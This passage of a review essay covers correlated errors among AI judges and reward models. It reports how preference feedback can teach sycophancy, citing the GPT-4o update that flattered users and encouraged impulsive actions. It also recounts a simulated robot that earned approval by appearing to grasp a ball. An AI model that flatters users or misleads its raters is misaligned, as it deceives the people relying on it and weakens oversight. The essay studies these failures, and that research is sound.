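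A simpler measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was also associated with about 5 points more agreement, even after controlling for the company.

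The expected figures hold only if every wrong option is equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the errors and two others attract 15% each, two models that err independently will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the agreement on Helm may therefore come from the questions.

Variation in question difficulty can have a similar effect. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and two models are each right on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each half. Each model is 50% accurate overall, so the chance agreement used in error consistency is 50%. They agree on 82% of the questions, which gives a k of 0.64 even though the models have no special connection. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards using an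 estimate of each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

Correcting for difficulty can also remove too much. Difficulty is measured by how many of the tested models fail a question, so a blind spot they all share counts as difficulty and is removed with it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent, and correlations emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. After the correction, the Hugging Face data still showed some structure that followed who had built the models.

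The choice of baseline matters for inferring shared concepts from shared errors. It matters much less for supervision, since the supervisor still misses the student's mistake if both fail a question because it is hard.

### Newer models as supervisors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with known preferred answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors, scored as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ carries about as much information as

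n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. By this formula, the three count as 1.4.

The correlation of 0.56 is based on few errors, since a judge with 92% accuracy is wrong on only 32 pairs. Errors in the answer key could explain much of it. If the key were wrong on 3% of pairs and both judges chose the better answer on those pairs, two otherwise independent judges with 92% accuracy would have an error correlation of about 0.36. The correlation was just as high (0.60) on a second set of comparisons, about safety, where the judges were right only 71% of the time. Errors in the key are less likely to explain that result.

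Weaker models' errors did not predict stronger models' errors well. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was 0.07 on RewardBench, although their accuracies would have allowed about 0.49. The frontier models in this comparison included three from Google's Gemini family. The low correlation counts against measuring a small, cheap model and assuming that its successor will make the same mistakes. It also means that a weaker model can add information to a panel of strong ones, although adding five weaker models did not make the verdicts more accurate than those of the three strongest judges alone.

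People seem to share fewer errors with one another than models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten people. The human estimate is rough because Kohli drew labels at random from a pool instead of following individual people. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

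Pairwise correlations can also understate the mistakes shared by a whole pool of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. There were 17 problems (5.2%) that every model failed, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Some of the 17 may reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic marking. If the failures are real, no vote among the models could correct them.

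### Reading representations instead of answers

A supervisor might avoid shared mistakes by reading a model's internal activity, since models can represent more than they say. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They compared the models' answers with linear probes fitted to their activity. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

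p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When answers and probes were set to accept the same number of claims, using probes reduced this share from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 versus 0.25).

Pairing models from different families helped little. It lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share did not fall at all. According to the formula, improving accuracy can reduce the share more than lowering the correlation. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation would lower the share from 9.8% to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 6.8%.

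Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share some mistakes, even when the right answers are unknown. They ask each model whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, and such errors were frequent among the probes. Raters could take the same test, which would expose some of their mistakes even if no one had suspected a particular bias.

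### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions twice, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

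One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, the marks a judge gave correlated with its similarity to the models it marked at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for every judge.

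A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even if it doesn't favor a familiar style. Suppose that a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on everything else. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions that both miss, the judge passes 72 answers instead of 60. A stronger model that is right on 90 questions, including the judge's 80, would get 86 if it gave the same wrong answer as the judge on 6 of the 10 that both miss. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones when one model's answers were used as the key for others.

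Training on such marks would reward the student for the 12 wrong answers it shares with the judge. These fall between inherited mistakes and shared blind spots, because the student made them before training but correct labels might have removed them. Comparing answers before training could give a fairly direct forecast here, because the judge's marks will preserve the wrong answers that it and the student already share. Goel and colleagues did not train students on these marks, so the forecast is untested.

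### What the models have in common

Shared architecture and shared training text are likelier causes of models choosing the same wrong answers than convergence on the structure of the world, which would explain only shared right answers. There is some evidence for both architecture and training text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Shuffling the inputs would not necessarily remove such similarity, so a comparison with untrained networks is still needed even when scores are calibrated against chance.

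In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of the four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. Related topics tend to appear together in text, so the groupings seem to reflect which words occur together in the training text more than a common understanding of meaning. Four models are too few to settle the matter.

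*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. A language model's observations are mostly text that people wrote, so that structure includes human categories and misconceptions as well as facts. The image and caption tests cannot easily separate the facts from the human categories and misconceptions, because people chose both the images and the words.

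Models can also converge with one another without converging on human concepts. In the brain comparisons, models' similarity to people levelled off while the models kept improving, whereas Goel and colleagues found that models' errors kept growing more alike. These studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that capable models have some things in common that people don't share. A developer would therefore still have to compare each new student with the raters directly. Where the overlap comes from common misconceptions in human writing, it may reveal mistakes that the student absorbed before any rater saw its answers.

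## Human biases in preference data and reward models

An experimenter can tell an inherited mistake from a shared blind spot by changing either the labels or the model while keeping the other fixed. Most research on human biases in preference data instead finds a bias in the labels and a similar one in the trained model, and infers that the first caused the second.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-studied bias after length. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user questioned its answers.

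The researchers tested whether raters had encouraged sycophancy by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Optimising answers against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

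A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a mistake, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to assess how far each answer agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is valid. It covers HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote between models) and Community Alignment (whose raters come from five countries). The table gives the share of pairs in which raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

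| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Only the Chatbot Arena raters strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, so a forecast for one group of raters may not hold for another.

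A student could also learn sycophancy from correct labels. If most users in the data are right, the better answer usually agrees with them, and a student that detects agreement more easily than truth may learn to reward agreement. This is not an inherited mistake by the definition used here, because correct labels would produce it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

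The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

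This is fairly direct testimony, from people who could see the training process, that feedback helped cause the fault. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment, made several changes at once, and didn't report training a version without the thumbs data. The company had also tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it, but testing which model people prefer can't reveal a fault that they like.

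### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

A preference of 59% to 41% seems too weak to explain an assistant that almost always gives way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how training could enlarge it. They start from the standard result that ideal training against a reward R multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βR) and then rescales, where β measures how hard training pushes for reward. If all answers that agree with a false claim have one score and all answers that correct it have another, this gives

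odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × gap)

where the gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score. Suppose that raters choose agreement 59% of the time and the reward model learns this exactly, which makes the gap 0.36. A model that agreed with 20% of false claims before training will agree with 26% when β is 1, 61% when β is 5 and 90% when β is 10. A model that began at 1% will reach only 6% when β is 5. The same labels and the same reward model therefore produce very different amounts of sycophancy, depending on how the student already behaves and how hard it trains. A similarity score between rater and student covers neither.

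Knowing which kind of answer usually wins is not enough to predict whether training will increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine correcting answers 55% of the time but loses to a tenth 99% of the time. Raters favor agreement in nine of the ten pairings, yet its average log-odds of winning are −0.28, so gentle training reduces sycophancy. Harder training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse this effect.

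Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. On about 30–40% of these, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. When they picked the highest-scoring of N answers, increasing N made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This confirms that the scores affect behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the scoring pattern came from the raters, because they did not vary the labels.

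### Reward models that depart from their raters

The reward model in the calculation above copied its raters faithfully, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can also depart from people's preferences. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each, a language model rewrote answers to add the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Both versions had therefore been through the rewriter and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the preference model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

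The conflict rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even a reward model that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly could conflict with the majority more often than the real models did. Suppose that each person prefers the list in a pair with a probability of 55%. Such a model would score the list slightly higher in every pair, but the majority of three people would choose the plain answer in about 43% of them. The conflict rate also counts disagreements in both directions. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but still conflicted with the majority on 40.6% of pairs.

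People and reward models preferred lists about equally often and conflicted on only 12.6% of pairs. This looks like ordinary inheritance, though a preference for lists may not be a mistake. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than half of the pairs. On average, people leaned slightly against the five features while the reward model leaned towards them, so the model's bias wasn't just an exaggerated human preference.

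A simple account of inheritance limits the student to errors that the supervisor makes, so it does not predict that a reward model will favor jargon when people don't. The training data suggest an explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often come with expertise, which raters have good reason to want. In the rewritten pairs, jargon came without added expertise and people liked it less, but the reward model still rewarded it. Raters could therefore have taught the model to value jargon even if all their choices were right.

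The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the ones who had labelled the training data, so some of the difference could be between the two groups of people. Still, a forecast that lists only the raters' own mistakes would probably miss errors of this kind. It would also need to include harmless features that tend to accompany good answers, particularly those the student can detect more easily than quality itself.

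Commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with such a judge could therefore end up with a more sycophantic student model.

### Which biases a linear correction removes

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked inside five reward models to see whether each bias depended on a single direction in the representation. For length, they took the difference between the model's average activity on long and on short correct answers as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity h for every new answer:

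h′ = h − (p · h)p

If the bias depends mainly on this direction, the correction should shrink it and leave other judgments unchanged. It did so for length bias and for a dislike of answers that express uncertainty. The correction also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions, though not in every model. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by less than one percentage point.

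The length results also show that a known human bias does not always appear in the model. An older reward model favoured long answers to school mathematics questions, as expected from raters' habits. Several newer ones penalised long answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A forecast based on raters' general habits would have been wrong about the direction of the bias in these newer models.

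Sycophancy persisted after the correction. The next table shows the share of questions on which each reward model favoured the user's suggested answer, counting only questions the model could answer correctly when the user suggested nothing.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer (ideal 0%) | User suggests the right answer (ideal 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
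| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. If the score were the sum of one amount for agreeing with the user and another for being correct, on separate directions, then removing the agreement direction would make the correct answer score highest on every question in the table, whatever the user had suggested. That didn't happen, so the models' agreement direction probably also carries information about correctness.

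A developer forecasting inherited mistakes might therefore detect a shared concept of length with a simple probe, but a probe for agreement would pick up something useful along with the mistake. However, Fein and colleagues classify biases by whether removing a single direction corrects them, and they caution that this does not establish whether a bias is strictly linear. Some reward models may also spread one bias over several directions, in which case this correction would fail even for a simple bias.

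The reward models also had a weaker bias towards or against the writing styles of particular language models, which also resisted correction. The correlation between style and reward was about 0.1 on average, but its magnitude was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some styles. Human raters may not share this bias, although they could have introduced it by preferring answers from certain models.

### Biases from the base model

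The three Skywork models in the table share a training pipeline but start from different language models. Their rates of harmful agreement range from 24% to 43%, a difference that raters can't explain. Developers usually build a reward model from a base model that has already learned from a huge amount of text (pretraining). Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how the base model affects the reward model's values in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They took questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used ten reward models to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom". Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".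 The base models' word probabilities had the same pattern.

The controlled test compared reward models trained from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and stopped changing about a third of the way through. In runs on another dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, more data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

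This is strong evidence that identical labels can produce different preferences. It is weaker evidence about mistakes, because neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, and raters usually compare long answers rather than single words. The result suggests that base models matter most when preference data are scarce or contain little information about the question.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested language models for biases that psychologists have found in people. One is anchoring, where mentioning 74% in a question about how much to allocate pulls the answer towards 74%. The researchers scored 32 such biases from −1 to 1 by comparing each model's answers with and without the biasing element. Two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each came with its own set of example instructions and answers. The researchers tuned each model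 on both sets, three times per set with different random seeds, to see whether the biases depended on the data or the base model.

The tuned models' biases mostly followed the base model. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how neatly items fall into groups, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 when they were grouped by tuning data, and 0.014 for random groupings. The pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

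A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The main experiment used only two base models, which also differ in design and size, so the result can't isolate the effect of the text they learned from. The tuning data were example answers, not human preferences, so the study does not measure how many biases raters add when models are later trained on their preferences.

A human-like error in a model therefore need not have come from its raters. The base model may have learned it from human writing, or it may have come from an automated judge's scores or the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the scores of an automated judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the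 instructions played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

Results from Itzhak and colleagues suggest that testing a base model before it sees any human feedback would miss some of the errors it already has. One of their tests measures the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After each was tuned on its own data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and when the researchers swapped the data, the scores mostly kept their directions. A base model can thus affect which bias appears after tuning without showing that bias beforehand.

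### Listing what raters reward

Most of the forecasts described so far require someone to suspect a mistake before looking for it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to extract candidates from the preference data:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into vectors with a text-embedding model, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using about four features out of a possible 32.
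3. Ask a language model to describe each feature in words, and keep the description only if it predicts where the feature appears in other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Applied to seven datasets, the features captured on average 67% of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved. Where raters had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched a feature that was active in that pair, compared with 33% for random inactive features. Some of the features were:

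| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |

The preferences often conflicted between datasets. For example, jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Individuals also differed within a dataset. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

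The refusal feature allowed one of the clearest tests of whether models inherit human biases through feedback. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and the preferred answer often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original choices, and it picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained again from the same base model. The score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tasks.

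Only the labels changed, so they must have caused the difference. This is close to the comparison needed to identify an inherited mistake, but it does not include training a language model on the reward model's scores. Reversing the labels also teaches the opposite preference instead of just removing the original one. A third copy trained without the 1,000 pairs would help separate the two effects.

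The items on the list are only possible mistakes. Raters in Community Alignment tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, even though three-quarters of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that raters did this because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant, just as the other reward models may have learned to credit jargon.

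The method is useful for measuring overlap because raters' choices track every feature on the list and a model's representation contains each one. These are roughly the conditions for a student to learn a mistake. But the representation comes from the embedding model, not the student. Fitting the features to the student's own activity before training would bring the list closer to a forecast, though no one has yet checked such a list against the errors a student later makes.

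Movva and colleagues' method would still miss a rater's tendency to accept a particular kind of false claim. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. The method also describes answers but not the circumstances in which people judged them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, so averaging over raters would not remove the error. They propose ways to test this but have no results yet. If such a shift exists, the method's feature list might include the kind of answer that stressed raters favour, but it would not show that stress was the reason.

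## Trials of feedback designed around measured overlap

If overlap affects which mistakes a student learns, developers could use it to choose raters whose errors a particular student won't learn, or to correct for what a rater failed to notice. Researchers have tried several such methods, but only one trial measured the overlap between teacher and learner, and its learners were people, not AI models. The others rely on the student, or a model acting as judge, already having the concepts it needs.

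### Matching teachers to learners

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a small teaching task in which overlap and accuracy can be set separately. A teacher and a learner each see the same items arranged on a grid. The teacher reveals the label of one example from near the middle of each category, and the learner has to label everything else. The experimenters reduce overlap by swapping items, so that neighbours on the teacher's grid may lie far apart on the learner's. The distances between the swapped items give the alignment score. The experimenters make the teacher less accurate by changing some of the labels it believes.

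The simulated learners gave each item the label of the nearest revealed example. They often did better with a well-aligned teacher who made errors than with an accurate teacher who was not well aligned. For a given error rate, more alignment helped unless that rate was too high. This exception makes sense because a well-aligned learner also follows its teacher closely when the teacher is wrong.

Machine teachers then taught 480 people. Half saw a grid of blank cells and half saw stick-figure dinosaurs whose shape varied with their position. The categories were either the four quadrants of the grid or its columns, and the teachers' alignment varied across six levels. People generally labelled more items correctly when their teacher was better aligned. The pattern was less clear for columns, where the correlation across the six levels was 0.86 with dinosaurs (p = 0.03) but 0.59 with blank cells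 (p = 0.22). Some participants ignored the nearest example and filled in patterns of tiles.

Sucholutsky and colleagues report that large errors can be offset by alignment. People did about equally well with a perfectly accurate teacher at an alignment of 0.3 and with one that had an error rate of 0.4 at an alignment of 0.8. However, every teacher that the participants met was perfectly accurate. The experimenters added the errors afterwards, by changing some of the correct answers and marking the participants' work again. If the changed answers are spread evenly over the other categories, a participant who got a share a of the items right can expect a new score of

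a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1)

where ε is the error rate and K is the number of categories. With four categories and an error rate of 0.4, a score of 80% becomes 51%. This calculation leaves out how people respond to a wrong label. In a real lesson, one wrong label out of four could mislead a participant about a whole quadrant, which would be a systematic error, whereas re-marking scatters the errors at random. The human results are therefore good evidence that alignment helps people learn from correct labels, but they don't show which wrong labels people would adopt.

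Sucholutsky and colleagues also used the simulated trade-off to assign learners to teachers. For each pair, they looked up the learner's predicted accuracy given the pair's alignment and the teacher's error rate, then gave each learner the teacher with the highest predicted accuracy. They tested this on 1,000 simulated learners and 30 teachers. In one version, learners came in clusters with similar grids, and in the other, each learner's grid was independent.

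| Assignment | Average accuracy, clustered | Average accuracy, independent | Top tenth of learners, clustered | Top tenth of learners, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 33% | 49% | 52% |
| Most accurate teacher for everyone | 37% | 39% | 53% | 57% |
| Matched on alignment and error rate | 38% | 39% | 55% | 61% |
| Best possible | 43% | 49% | 60% | 71% |

Using alignment to match teachers with learners raised average accuracy by at most one point over using the most accurate teacher, although the best possible assignment would have raised it by 6 to 10 points. The gain may have been small partly because the experimenters worked out the trade-off on grids with categories in columns and applied it to grids with categories in rows.

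The results may not carry over to AI students. These learners saw one label per category, while a reward model trains on thousands of judgments, so it has more chances to make up for a poor match with its raters.

### Inferring concepts and values together

A rater's choice depends on what the rater wants and what the rater noticed. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, usually ignores what they noticed. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes that this person knows about bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

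In the standard method, an observer watches a person take a series of actions, ζ, and calculates how probable each possible reward R is:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(R) × P(ζ | R, T)

T describes how the world responds to each action. The last term is the probability that someone who wanted R, and who planned with full knowledge of T, would have acted this way. Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the simplified picture of the world that the person has in mind, and infer it together with the reward:

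P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(R, T̃) × P(ζ | R, T̃)

They also give a limit on how much performance can suffer if the observer ignores T̃:

loss ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times higher. This shows that the loss could be very large in tasks where the distant future matters, not that it will be.

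To test whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some walls have notches, pale squares that are easy to overlook but can be walked through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker prefers pink but doesn't know about the notches. It can reach pink without them in only one of three mazes, so it goes to pink once and to yellow twice.

Invented numbers show how the two methods differ. Suppose people go to their preferred goal 95% of the time when they believe they can reach both. An observer who assumes that the walker knows about the notches will conclude that the walker is 19 times as likely to prefer yellow as pink. An observer who starts with even odds on both the walker's preference and whether the walker knows about the notches will end up 91% confident that the walker prefers pink.

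The actual models behaved the same way. The model that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong in this case, while the joint model was right. When the walker knew about the notches, the two models did about equally well.

One hundred people watched the same walkers. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred a preference for pink, and in each of the other three cases 98% or 99% were right. Their judgments correlated with the joint model's at 0.97 and with the reward-only model's at 0.76. These correlations are based on only four cases, and the hardest one accounts for most of the difference between them. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can account for another person's concepts when told which ones to consider, but not that they would do so unprompted.

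Rane and colleagues' model chose between two descriptions of the world that the researchers had written by hand, one with notches and one without. It did not compute a similarity score. To use the method on raters' choices, a developer would need to list what raters might fail to notice. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a real setting has far too many features to write out this way.

### Modelling what a rater believed

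*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to feedback on an AI system's behaviour. It describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes just held its hand in front of it. People watching on video approved because they thought the robot had succeeded. Lang and Forré propose crediting this approval to grasping the ball, which is what the raters believed they saw.

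They describe any behaviour x by a list of features. Let λ(x) be how strongly each feature is really present, ε(x) how strongly the rater believes it is present, and r how much the rater values each feature. Then

true value of x = λ(x) · r

rater's score for x = ε(x) · r

Someone who knows λ and ε can use the raters' scores to solve for r, then use r to calculate the true values. With no other information about r, this works for every behaviour if each λ(x) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε that the rater formed about the scored examples. Lang and Forré call this condition completeness.

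One example concerns computer code with four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater scores four pieces of code and fails to notice a security flaw in one of them. If the rater believes none of the code has a security flaw, the scores contain no information about how bad such flaws are, so a reward that favours security flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalises them.

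Adding one piece of code in which the rater does notice a flaw solves the problem. Suppose the rater values a security flaw at −5 and validity at 3 (invented values). The code with the unnoticed flaw scores 3, and otherwise identical code with a noticed flaw scores −2. The difference gives the value of a flaw, −5, so the first score can be corrected to −2 even though the rater never noticed that flaw.

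Raters don't have to catch every problem, but they must catch each kind some of the time. If they never notice invented citations, for instance, this method can't estimate from their scores how much they would mind them. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill the gap, such as when developers already know that the value of one feature is the opposite of another's.

Nobody can write down a real rater's λ and ε, so Lang and Forré suggest using a capable model's internal activity in their place. One version of the model processes the full behaviour, and another processes what the rater saw, as the rater would understand it. They suggest three ways to make the second version:

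- give the same model only the information that the rater had, if missing information is the sole problem
- tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator
- use a copy from earlier in its training, which may miss the same things as the rater

Developers would fit a linear probe to predict the raters' scores from the second version's activity, then apply it to the first version's activity to estimate true values.

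The proposal relies on overlap but doesn't measure it. It requires that a single linear map can turn the first version's activity into the features that are really present, and the second version's activity into the features the rater believes are present. Researchers could partly test this by measuring the share of variance that a linear map from the model to the rater explains, on items that include some the rater misjudged. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments.

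A probe that reads the model's internal activity can also end up as a human simulator. If that activity includes a feature for "a person would approve of this", a probe that uses only this feature will fit the raters' scores perfectly but predict approval instead of value. In Lang and Forré's terms, completeness fails, because when a rater has missed something, approval no longer matches what the other features imply.

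### Giving doubtful judgments less weight

Another approach leaves the rater's concepts aside and reduces the influence of judgments that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from the usual formula for a rater's choice, with one extra number:

P(rater picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

β represents how reliably a rater's choices follow the rater's real preferences. Developers normally use the same value for every judgment. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one each time:

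β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ and the steepness k control how sharply β falls as D rises. For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a D of 0.1 gives a β of 0.98 and a D of 0.9 gives a β of 0.02. Because D depends on the answer the rater chose, a rater who avoids the bias on a tricky question still gets full weight.

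Changing β for all judgments at once would not change which answer scores higher. If three out of four labels favour a biased answer, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer higher by (log 3)/β, so a smaller β only widens the gap. With separate weights of 0.02 for the biased labels and 0.98 for the correct one, the correct answer scores higher.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. Horter and colleagues turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the one the bias would produce. They simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer, trained a reward model on their choices, and then trained a language model to earn high rewards. Before this training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

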